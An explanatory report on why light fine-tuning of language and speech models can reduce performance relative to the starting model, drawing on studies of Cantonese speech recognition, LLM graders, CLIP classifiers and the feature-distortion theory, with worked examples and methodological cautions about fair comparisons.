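# Why light fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks it could already do

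## What fine-tuning changes, and what counts as getting worse

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on examples of a task, such as several hundred customer emails, each paired with the reply a company would like to send. It usually makes the model better at that task. But after light fine-tuning, the model sometimes does worse than the original would have done with a plain instruction, occasionally even on the task the examples were meant to teach. Identifying these cases requires being clear about what the training changes and what the tuned model is being compared with.

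A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the scale at tens of trillions of tokens. The result is a raw pretrained model, or base model, which continues text but has no settled habit of following instructions. Post-training uses far smaller datasets to turn it into a finished assistant. Fine-tuning can start from either kind of model, and this report calls the model as it stood just before fine-tuning the starting model.

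### Training on reference answers

The commonest method is supervised fine-tuning. Its data are pairs, each made of a prompt x and a reference answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the parameters θ so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The fine-tuning loss is the sum, over all tokens of the reference answers in the dataset, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token after the prompt and the earlier reference tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. Prompt tokens are normally not counted.

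Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference answer has two tokens, "Canberra" and a marker that ends the answer. An assistant that tends to reply in full sentences might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and the end marker only 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. A little training might raise the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.51 + 0.11 = 0.62. Nearly nine tenths of that improvement comes from stopping after one word, and hardly any from geography. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that supervised fine-tuning has to absorb both the features that matter for the task and those that don't, because nothing in a reference answer labels which are which.

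The training program processes the data in small batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each one. Each adjustment is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) examined how this training changes Gemma 3 1B, a small assistant, by tuning separate copies on 2,000 examples of one task each. Chopra compared the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, before and after tuning. Their directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 (1 means identical directions). Chopra then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them down into many finer features. For a task about sentence meaning, the similarity of these features at a late layer was 0.56. For another task, calling software tools, it fell to 0.87 after fifty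 examples. Light training can therefore change the finer features considerably while leaving the overall direction of the activations almost unchanged. These are measurements of representations, not test scores, so they don't establish whether the changes make the model worse.

### Prompting, full fine-tuning and LoRA

Prompting can get a model to do a task without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the terms the field still uses. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets a plain-language instruction with no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, and the weights stay the same. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent zero-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot. Fine-tuning at that time used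 thousands of examples or more and generally worked better, though Brown and colleagues already warned that a model tuned on narrow data may fit them too closely and do poorly elsewhere. Current assistants do many tasks well from an instruction alone, so there are now more abilities that a small fine-tune could damage.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them. The weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA replaces a matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, with W + γBA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. B and A together hold r(d + k) trainable numbers, far fewer than W holds, because the rank r is small. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with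 d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, where B and A hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. B is initially zero, so training starts from exactly the original model.

The LoRA add-on is still sizeable when summed over a whole model. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with over 7 billion parameters, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts about 2.5 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but falls behind once the data exceed what the add-on can store.

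### Three senses of "light"

A fine-tune can be light because it uses few examples, runs for few steps, or trains few parameters. It can be light in one of these ways but not in the others, so a finding about one may not hold for the rest.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B, a raw pretrained model, on 400 long worked solutions, repeating the set 128 times for a total of 51,200 steps. On hard mathematics and science tests, this model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher than a copy trained on 51,200 different examples once each.

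A fine-tune can also use few steps but plenty of data. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained all the parameters of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game, using 100,000 examples and saving copies (checkpoints) along the way. The best copy on a changed version of the game was checkpoint 140 of 1,100. Stopping there would have made the fine-tune light only in its number of steps.

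Morris and colleagues used a version of LoRA with only 13 trainable parameters to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 school mathematics problems. The model reached 83 percent with supervised fine-tuning and 91 percent with reinforcement learning, which samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones.

Training only a few parameters, as LoRA does, often limits the damage from fine-tuning, but it doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. After Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming exercises, it averaged 0.51 on three tests of common sense and science with rank-64 LoRA, and 0.41 with full fine-tuning. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes LoRA runs that had nearly the same accuracy on the trained task and behaved very differently elsewhere, depending on the learning rate and the scaling factor, with some losing more of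 the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did.

### Four kinds of regression

A regression is a drop in performance relative to the starting model. What sort of regression it is depends on what one measures.

The plainest way for a model to get worse is to score lower on the task it was trained on, when tested on new inputs from the same source as the training examples (in-distribution inputs). *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a Gemini 2.5 model fell from 73.17 to 72.50 percent after supervised fine-tuning on Spider, a collection of questions to translate into database queries. The training did not improve the score, but the drop of two thirds of a point may be chance, and only a statistical test on the individual questions could settle that.

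The task can also stay the same while the inputs shift, which makes them out-of-distribution. Jin and colleagues use a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test. In one run, between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, accuracy rose from 24.8 to 76.1 percent under the trained rule and fell from 16.2 to 4.7 percent under the shifted rule. The drop is measured from an early checkpoint, so calling it a regression would require the model's score before any training.

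A model may also get worse at entirely different tasks. When Jin and colleagues tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on worked mathematics, its average on mathematics tests rose from 59.7 to 62.5. But its score for following precise instructions fell from 61.4 to 52.1, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 67.0 to 59.5. Here the baseline does seem to be the starting model, since the baseline scores match the untouched model's on every test listed for both.

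Lastly, a model can get worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or whether its confidence matches how often it is right. The same mathematics training lowered a safety score from 74.5 to 70.1. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning narrowed the range of programs their model wrote for a given problem, and that LoRA preserved more of that range.

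Overfitting, in the ordinary sense, means that loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on fresh examples from the same source. A model can get worse at other tasks without overfitting. In the Llama card-game run of Jin and colleagues, loss on fresh in-distribution games kept falling while the model got worse at the shifted game. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, loss on fresh examples rose with repetition, yet at a fixed number of steps the average benchmark score of Olmo3-7B rose from 17 percent with one pass over the data to 39 percent with 32 passes. Repetition helped the smaller Qwen3-4B only up to a point, as its score peaked at 29 percent with 8 passes and fell to 12 percent with 128. A loss curve is therefore a poor way to find regressions, since it can miss real ones and suggest false ones.

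Catastrophic forgetting is the older name for a severe loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new, so it overlaps mainly with the decline on other tasks. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) points out that "forgetting" can also mean that a model training on a single task gets a training item right at one epoch and wrong at the next. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, also count item by item, but across stages of training. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage and incorrectly after. By that count, models that were already trained as assistants forgot very little when tuned on small sets of worked reasoning examples, which is evidence against treating regression as the normal result of light fine-tuning. A model can also forget an item in this sense without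 losing the knowledge. The knowledge may be intact but harder to retrieve (spurious forgetting), or the model may be forcing its answer into the format of the training answers (format overfitting).

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

All these definitions require comparing two models while holding constant the starting model, the prompt, the test items, the decoding (the rule for choosing tokens from the probabilities) and the parsing (the script that finds the final answer in the output).

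In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) come close to the ideal. They tested eight models on extracting merchant names, addresses and similar details from bank transaction strings. They ran each model under two prompts, with and without a LoRA add-on, and kept the decoding, scoring and 1,213 test records the same. Tuning improved all 16 pairs of model and prompt, by 21 to 92 points of F1, a score that penalizes both missed and spurious answers. The size of the gain depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The untuned Qwen 3.5 0.8B scored 0.02 under one prompt and 0.27 under the other, and after tuning it reached about 0.95 under both, so switching to the better prompt shrinks the 92-point gain by about a quarter. Huang and colleagues chose the best of twelve checkpoints by its score on the test records, which inflates the tuned models' scores. This hardly matters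 with gaps this wide, but it could easily hide a loss as small as the one on Spider.

Using a baseline from another paper can also change whether fine-tuning appears to help or hurt. In their text, Morris and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning, but their main table lists 88.2 percent, a figure they took from an earlier publication. The model scores 83 percent after supervised fine-tuning, which is a gain of seven points over the first baseline but a loss of about five from the second.

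Parsing can create a difference in scores without any difference in ability. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, audited an automated search for better settings around a small model tuned on the biology of ageing. The search had reported a gain that held up on a second portion of the data. But the original settings gave the model so little room to reason that the scoring script could not find an answer in any of 556 test rows, and the gain came from rows that became readable. Fine-tuning can raise or lower a score in the same way. Harmon and colleagues found that some models tuned on programming data replied with a number when the test required the letter of an option, so the measured forgetting depended on how answers were extracted. Raw pretrained models need particular care because they have not been trained to keep to an output format. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always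 Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) handles this by using a second small model solely to find the answer in the text.

Sometimes the prompt has to change along with the model. One can still measure the effect of each change separately, as *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) does for extracting relations between people and things from text. It changes the checkpoint first, with the prompt fixed, and then changes the prompt on the new checkpoint, so the two effects add up to the total difference.

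Many reports of successful fine-tuning compare a small tuned model with a larger untuned one, rather than with the same small model before tuning. *When Rubrics Change* (2026), on the automatic grading of essays, makes both comparisons. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from an F1 of 0.222 under zero-shot prompting to 0.353, and the best tuned version roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Only the comparison with 0.222 helps show whether fine-tuning made the model worse. The comparison with a larger model can't show this, because the tuned model may have started ahead and got worse, or improved and still be behind.

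## When small-data fine-tuning falls below zero-shot prompting

In most direct comparisons, fine-tuning on a small dataset improves a model's performance on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. The best-documented cases where a fine-tuned model does worse than zero-shot prompting come from tests on inputs that differ from the training data, mostly with models that already did the task well. Both patterns have exceptions, and many of the comparisons change more than one variable at once.

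### Scripted and conversational Cantonese

For a speech recognition model, "zero-shot" means transcribing recordings with the released model, without further training. In *When Does Fine-Tuning Hurt?*, Cheung, Lam and Wu (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-ASR, which already transcribes Cantonese well, on 6,292 scripted utterances, a little over six hours of speech. They trained a LoRA add-on to the part of the model that writes the text, for three passes over the data, and varied only the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed to turn the output into the reference transcript, divided by the length of that transcript. The table gives this rate in percent, averaged over two runs per setting for the smaller model and three for the larger.

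| Model | Learning rate | Scripted speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | zero-shot | 11.30 | 11.38 |
| | 0.0001 | 4.66 | 14.58 |
| | 0.00003 | 3.93 | 12.96 |
| | 0.00001 | 3.84 | 12.08 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | zero-shot | 9.69 | 9.09 |
| | 0.0001 | 3.31 | 14.12 |
| | 0.00003 | 3.02 | 13.02 |
| | 0.00001 | 3.16 | 11.77 |

In every setting, fine-tuning cut errors on scripted speech by more than half but raised errors on conversation. Cheung and colleagues made 15 tuned copies and ran each on three recorded conversations. All 45 error rates were higher than the untuned model's on the same recording. These results aren't independent, because the three recordings contain only six speakers and about 1.1 hours of speech. When Cheung and colleagues retrained every configuration on different hardware, they got nearly the same numbers. They also ran the retrained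 copies on a public Cantonese benchmark of 7,060 short clips, and every copy did worse than zero-shot. The larger model's error rate on the benchmark rose from 6.26 to 10.32 percent when it was tuned at the highest learning rate.

The highest learning rate came from the standard recipe of a public speech recognition challenge. Cutting it to a tenth kept the whole gain on scripted speech and removed about half of the loss on conversational speech in the larger model and nearly four fifths in the smaller one. Much of the loss under the standard recipe was therefore avoidable, though no learning rate in the experiment removed it entirely.

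Some of the loss comes from spelling differences. Written Cantonese can represent the same spoken word with different characters, and the tuned models learned the spellings in the training transcripts, which differ from those in the conversation transcripts. Cheung and colleagues rescored two of the larger model's runs after standardizing numerals and 15 such variants. This removed 54 percent of the extra errors in one run and 45 percent in the other, but the error rates were still 11.6 and 11.8 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for the untuned model. In one of the remaining errors, a phrase meaning "full-attendance bonus" was transcribed as a meaningless string of characters.

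Cheung and colleagues also tuned Whisper, an older family of speech models from OpenAI that handles Cantonese badly. Full fine-tuning cut the error rate of the smallest Whisper model they used from 62.7 percent zero-shot to 28.5 percent on the three conversations. Whisper's weaker start may not fully explain the contrast with Qwen3-ASR, because the training data also differed. They tuned Whisper on 23,304 utterances, 73 percent of them from other Cantonese collections. Comparing languages within the Whisper experiments keeps the training data the same. The full fine-tunes that reduced errors on Cantonese raised them on Mandarin, which Whisper already transcribed well, by 2.1 to 2.6 points at all three model sizes. But the training data contained no Mandarin, so the increase could be due to that as well as to Whisper's stronger start in the language.

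### Models that grade answers

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained language models to grade other models' answers from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, in English, Spanish and Basque. They used about 100,000 examples per language and updated all the weights, so this was not light fine-tuning. The study is still useful evidence because they gave a small model and a large one the same training.

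The judges were two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. They graded answers from two collections. RECON contains answers that GPT-4o wrote to deserve a particular grade, and it was built the same way as the training data. FLASK contains grades from human annotators. The main measure was the correlation between the model's grades and the reference grades, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

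Fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's correlation on English RECON from 0.80 to 0.90 but lowered its correlation on FLASK from 0.59 to 0.44 in English, from 0.48 to 0.35 in Spanish and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Basque. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on both collections in all three languages, and its English FLASK correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.39. The paper's tables also list a second, lower set of zero-shot FLASK correlations for the large model (0.52 in English), and the tuned model scores below those too.

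Zubiaga and colleagues traced part of the change to the spread of the grades. With each pass over the training data, the large model gave the top grade of 5 more often. Mean squared error, a second measure, penalizes grades that are systematically too high, while correlation does not. By that measure, the small model got worse on English and Spanish FLASK even as its correlation improved, and the large model got better on Basque. So whether training helped the small model depends partly on whether the user needs accurate grades or only a sensible ranking of the answers.

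The study also found an apparent loss on the kind of data used in training. The ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama's correlation on English RECON fell from 0.81 before fine-tuning to 0.79 after. A difference that small on 500 items may be chance, and the same model improved in Spanish and Basque. Output format cannot explain the drop, because Zubiaga and colleagues forced every model to answer in the required form.

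*When Rubrics Change* reports the opposite result in another grading experiment. After training on about 350 student essays, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat its own zero-shot performance on new essays, even though the scoring criteria were also new. Most of the improvement was in macro F1, which gives rare grades as much weight as common ones, while accuracy rose only from 37.2 to 39.9 percent. The untuned model had given most essays one of a few common grades, and training taught it to use the whole scale. The comparison was not fully matched, however, because the tuned model wrote a short justification before each grade and the untuned one gave only the grade.

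### A falling loss and a lower score

Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, fine-tuned TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. To study training spread over many devices, Franklin simulated ten devices that trained LoRA add-ons separately, and tried several ways of pooling the add-ons. On 500 Alpaca examples kept out of training, the loss fell from 1.94 to between 1.33 and 1.36. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 62.6 percent to between 55.2 and 56.2 percent, depending on the pooling method.

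TinyLlama's score did drop, but probably not because the model lost reading comprehension. The correct answer to about 62 percent of BoolQ questions is "yes", so a model that always answered yes would match the untuned TinyLlama's score. Franklin suggests that fine-tuning weakened a tendency to answer yes. If so, the model had little comprehension to lose. The evidence is thin, because the BoolQ figures come from 500 questions and a single random seed. All three pooling methods used the same questions and seed, so their agreement adds little evidence.

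The training data may have contributed. About 40 percent of Alpaca examples come with an extra input, such as a passage to summarize, and Franklin left these inputs out. In those examples, the model was learning to follow instructions without the text they refer to, which seems like poor preparation for answering questions about a passage. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation, and one result counts against it. Franklin prepared the data the same way for Llama 3.2 3B, whose BoolQ accuracy rose from 70.6 percent to about 74 percent, averaged over three seeds.

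### Why a new classifier starts behind

In 2021, OpenAI estimated how many labelled examples a trained classifier needs to match zero-shot prompting of its CLIP model. CLIP represents images and captions as lists of numbers, called features, so that an image and a fitting caption have similar features. To sort pet photographs zero-shot, a user writes one caption for each breed, such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet", and CLIP chooses the caption that best matches each photograph. OpenAI compared this with an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images, using the same image features. The trained classifier needed an estimated median of 5.4 labelled examples per class to match the zero-shot one, with a range from less than one to 184 across datasets. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, it needed 16 per class, or about 16,000 labelled images.

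The two classifiers have the same mathematical form. Each computes a score for every class c and picks the highest:

score(c) = w_c · f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of features of the image x, and w_c is a list of weights for the class. The zero-shot classifier uses the features of the caption as w_c, so its weights already reflect what the class means. The new classifier must learn its weights from the examples alone. One photograph of a boxer on a lawn is equally consistent with a class of dogs, of brown things or of outdoor scenes, and only more photographs can rule out the wrong readings. OpenAI also tried to combine the two approaches by penalizing the new classifier for moving away from the caption's weights, but the best penalty it found was often so strong that the result was simply the zero-shot classifier. With all the labelled data, the trained classifier beat the zero-shot one on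 most datasets, usually by 10 to 25 percent.

This handicap applies when fine-tuning replaces the part of the model that gives the answer. It does not apply to the Cantonese models or the graders, which began training at their zero-shot level. A model can fall below that level only if training changes something that was working, such as how it tends to choose an answer or how it represents the input internally (feature distortion).

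### Where fine-tuning came out ahead

All 16 matched pairs improved in the merchant extraction study by Huang and colleagues, where conditions favoured fine-tuning. The task was to fill ten fields from a bank transaction string, following house rules that a model was unlikely to infer. For example, a store number belongs to the merchant's name, while an order number goes into a separate field. The training set had 6,125 examples, and the test strings came from the same source.

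Some of the untuned models' errors were in formatting. Under one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B copied the whole transaction into an eleventh field in 69 percent of records. The best untuned configuration, Qwen 3.5 4B with the shorter prompt, followed the exact output specification in only 4 percent of records but still had an F1 of 0.76, because the scoring treated a missing field as an empty one. Under this lenient scoring, fine-tuning raised the share of records with all ten values correct from 47 to 92 percent, so the model learned what to put in the fields as well as how to format them.

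Much smaller datasets can be enough for some tasks. Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, tuned Gemma 3 4B to label each word's part of speech. Full fine-tuning reached competitive accuracy with 16 examples, while LoRA needed about 64. The model evidently had most of this skill already, since one worked example in the prompt gave 83.5 percent accuracy. With 64 examples, few-shot prompting still beat both kinds of fine-tuning on this task and three similar ones, but the gap had mostly closed with 128.

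On a harder task, finding the word that governs each word in a sentence, the model learned its sixteen training examples perfectly but scored close to zero on new sentences. On two kinds of planning puzzle, fine-tuning clearly beat few-shot prompting. This suggests that worked examples in a prompt can bring out a skill the model already has but are a poor way to teach it a new one.

Full fine-tuning on the word-labelling task also badly damaged the model's performance on other tasks. With 64 examples, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell to zero, and the model began labelling the words in other tasks' instructions instead of following them. Bohnet and colleagues deliberately left out early stopping and other safeguards, and their highest learning rate was 100 times the one Zubiaga and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. At a tenth of that rate, the model kept its general knowledge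 but failed to learn the task. The result is best read as a warning about default settings, since a rate in between might have let the model learn the task and keep its general knowledge.

It might seem natural to combine the two methods by tuning a model and then giving it worked examples as well. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for caution. The paper analyses linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism inside language models, on the problem of predicting a number y from inputs x by a linear rule θ. Suppose training adjusts all the parameters to make the best prediction for one target rule with no examples in the prompt. Adding examples then makes the prediction worse, even for the target rule. As the number of examples grows, the error approaches

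σ² + θᵀΣθ

where σ² is the variance of the random noise in y and Σ describes the spread of the inputs. If the inputs average zero, this is the error of a model that answers zero every time. In the paper's numerical illustration the error is 0.1 without examples and climbs towards 1 with many. The proof covers a simplified model and says nothing about how large the effect is in a commercial assistant. It does show that a tuned model can improve under one kind of prompt and get worse under another on the same task.

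### Break-even counts answer a different question

According to a widely quoted rule of thumb, about 100 labelled examples are enough for fine-tuning to beat prompting. The rule comes from *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024), which compared fine-tuned small models, mainly BERT and RoBERTa, with larger models that were only prompted, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. The table shows the total number of labelled examples the best fine-tuned model needed to overtake the best zero-shot one. The last column applies a stricter standard that accounts for variation between runs.

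| Dataset | Task | Ahead on average | Ahead allowing for variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | positive or negative review | 350 | 900 |
| MRPC | same meaning or not | 350 | 500 |
| CoLA | grammatical or not | 350 | 700 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no reading questions | 4,250 | 6,000 |
| AG News | topic of a news item | 40 | 60 |
| TREC | type of question | 30 | 50 |
| SNIPS | what a user wants | 30 | 40 |
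| DBPedia | topic of an entry | 40 | 40 |

The number of examples varies widely around the average, from 30 for sorting questions by type to more than 4,000 for answering questions about a passage. More importantly, these numbers compare different models. BERT needs a newly trained output layer before it can classify, so it starts at a disadvantage for the same reason as the new classifier on CLIP's features. The table can help decide when to replace a large prompted model with a small specialized one, but not whether to fine-tune the large one.

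Pecher and colleagues come closer to that question with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Zephyr, which they tested both with prompting and after LoRA fine-tuning. Tuning these larger models on only ten labelled examples gave results close to those from tuning on the full dataset, and better than those from prompting. This is good evidence that a tiny dataset is not harmful in itself, at least for classifying texts like those in the training data.

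### Variation between runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice on a small dataset can give noticeably different results. Pecher and colleagues measured this by repeating each fine-tuning of BERT and RoBERTa 100 times with different random seeds. The seed determined which examples went into the training set, their order, the initial values of new weights and other random choices. For the stricter column of the table, they required the fine-tuned model's mean score minus one standard deviation to exceed the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation. Meeting that standard took, on average, two to three times as many labels. On film reviews (SST2), fine-tuning with between 350 and 900 examples scores higher than prompting on average, but an unlucky run can still score lower.

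Small samples vary a lot by chance. Suppose someone draws 16 reviews at random from a large collection that is half positive and half negative. About one draw in five will contain at least 11 of one kind, and a model trained on such a draw may learn to favour the more common answer. With 1,000 reviews, a split this lopsided practically never happens. A single mislabelled or unusual review also makes up a sixteenth of the smaller dataset but only a thousandth of the larger one.

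The Cantonese study shows that this variation can be hard to see on the trained task. At the highest learning rate, the three runs of the larger model had a standard deviation of 0.06 points on scripted speech, which they were trained on, and 0.58 points on conversation. The average loss on conversation was 5 points, too large for this variation to explain.

The choice of test questions adds a separate error, which repeating the training doesn't reduce. A score of about 60 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so a drop of 1 or 2 points in a single run on a test of that size is weak evidence of a regression.

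### What separates the losses from the gains

Of these conditions, the learning rate has the cleanest test, because Cheung and colleagues changed nothing else. Performance on conversation fell less at lower learning rates for both model sizes.

There is also fairly direct evidence that the distance between training and test inputs matters. The tuned Cantonese models and the large Latxa judge each improved on a familiar test set and got worse on an unfamiliar one, with the same weights used for both. Losses on familiar inputs are rarer and smaller, such as the Llama judge's 0.02 drop in correlation in English and the drop of two thirds of a point on the Spider database questions. But distance alone doesn't produce a loss, since the essay grader improved on new essays under new criteria. It is also unclear which kind of distance matters, because scripted and conversational speech differ in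 speakers, vocabulary, pace and spelling all at once.

A given dataset and training recipe seem to pull different models towards a similar level of performance, which improves a model that starts below that level and worsens one that starts above it. Zubiaga and colleagues gave a small judge and a large one the same data and training, and on FLASK the weaker judge's correlation rose while the stronger one's fell. On English FLASK, the weaker judge went from 0.30 to 0.39 and the stronger one from 0.59 to 0.44. The two Cantonese models started with error rates of 11.4 and 9.1 percent on conversation and ended at 14.6 and 14.1 percent with the standard recipe. In the merchant study, F1 ranged from 0 to 0.76 for the untuned models and from 0.86 to 0.97 for the tuned ones. This is an inference from a few studies, and Franklin's results don't fit it, because the weaker model got worse on BoolQ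 and the stronger one improved, which widened the gap between them.

The novelty of the required format is the least tested of these conditions. The largest gains came on the merchant task, which has an unusual ten-field output. This suggests that fine-tuning helps most when the model has not seen the format before, but none of these studies varied only the format's familiarity while keeping the task fixed. The merchant task would be a good place to test this, by restricting the untuned models to the ten permitted fields and adding a few worked examples to the prompt. Any advantage the tuned models still had could not be due to the layout of the answer.

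## Feature distortion

Several models in the previous section improved on inputs like their training data and got worse on others. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues gave the best-known explanation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They argued that fine-tuning changes how a model represents inputs like the training examples more than it changes how the model represents other inputs. The last layer then adapts to the changed representations and gives wrong answers on the other inputs. Their proof covers a simplified model with a new last layer, and their experiments used image classifiers. Language models usually keep their existing last layer, so it is less clear how far the theory applies to them.

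### Features, heads and linear probing

A neural network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is most of the network, turns an input into features. The head, usually a single final layer, turns those features into a score for each possible answer.

Developers usually teach a pretrained feature extractor new classes by attaching a new head whose weights start out random or zero. Linear probing trains only this head. OpenAI used this method to measure how many labels a classifier on CLIP's features needs. Full fine-tuning trains the head and the extractor together.

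### Why some features change and others don't

The simplified model predicts a number from an input x by computing vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns the input into features and v is the head. Kumar and colleagues make three main assumptions.

The pretrained features are good in the sense that some head on top of them would give nearly correct answers for all inputs, including those missing from the training data.

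The head is untrained, so it starts far from that ideal head.

Some test inputs lie outside the span of the training data, which is everything one can produce by scaling the training inputs and adding them together. A smaller dataset usually has a smaller span, which is why the theory matters for light fine-tuning.

Training reduces the squared error L over the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Its gradient with respect to B, which gives the direction of each adjustment, is

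∇L = 2 Σᵢ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

If an input direction u is at right angles to every training input, then xᵢᵀu = 0 for all i. Multiplying the gradient by u gives zero, because every term in the sum contains xᵢᵀu. Each training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from B, so Bu, the features of u, never changes. The features of the training inputs do change, for as long as the model makes errors on them. The head ends up suited to the changed features but also has to work with the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues assume infinitely small training steps, so the effect doesn't depend on a high learning rate.

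### A worked example

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and the correct output is 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. The starting model computes a single feature with weights (0.6, 0.8). These are proportional to the true weights, so the feature is perfect and the model only needs the right head. The one training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1.2.

Linear probing has to find a head v with 0.6v = 1.2, so v = 2. The model's overall weights are then 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is the true rule, even though the training data contained nothing about the second input number.

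Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and can also change the feature weights, which we can call a and b. The model's error on the training example is e = va − 1.2. With very small steps, the three parameters change at these rates:

dv/dt = −2ea  da/dt = −2ev  db/dt = 0

The second feature weight, b, stays at 0.8 because the training input has a zero in that position. The first two equations imply that v·dv/dt = a·da/dt, so the difference of squares v² − a² stays constant throughout training. It starts at 0² − 0.6² = −0.36. Training ends when va = 1.2. Substituting a² = v² + 0.36 into v²a² = 1.44 gives

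v²(v² + 0.36) = 1.44

The positive solution is v² ≈ 1.033, so v ≈ 1.017 and a ≈ 1.180.

| | Head | Feature weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | | | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Linear probing | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.017 | (1.180, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.81 |

Both methods fit the training example perfectly. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the first feature weight, so the head only had to reach about half its ideal value. That value is too small for the second input number, whose feature weight didn't grow.

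Stopping early would not help here. The prediction for (0, 1) is always 0.8v, and v rises from 0 to 1.017 during training, so the prediction is closest to the true value at the end, when it is still only half of it.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version. At every moment of fine-tuning, the out-of-distribution error satisfies

√error ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

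Here σ measures how far the test inputs extend in the direction where they vary least, k is the number of features, ‖w‖ is the length of the true weight vector, and ε is the error in the starting features. θ is an angle between the directions that the starting features depend on and those missing from the training data, and φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one. In the worked example, if test inputs vary equally in both directions, the bound is 0.36 and the actual root-mean-square error after training is 0.79. If the head starts at its ideal value, φ is zero and the theorem no longer guarantees any error.

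### The image experiments

To test whether real networks behave this way, Kumar and colleagues trained on six image datasets and tested on ten sets of images that differed from the training data. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, or trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. On images like those used in training, full fine-tuning averaged 85 percent accuracy and linear probing 83 percent. On the ten sets of different images, fine-tuning averaged 59 percent and linear probing 66 percent. The sketch dataset contributes a lot to this gap, since fine-tuning scored 55.5 percent on it and linear probing 79.7 percent. Without it, linear probing would still lead by 5 points on average.

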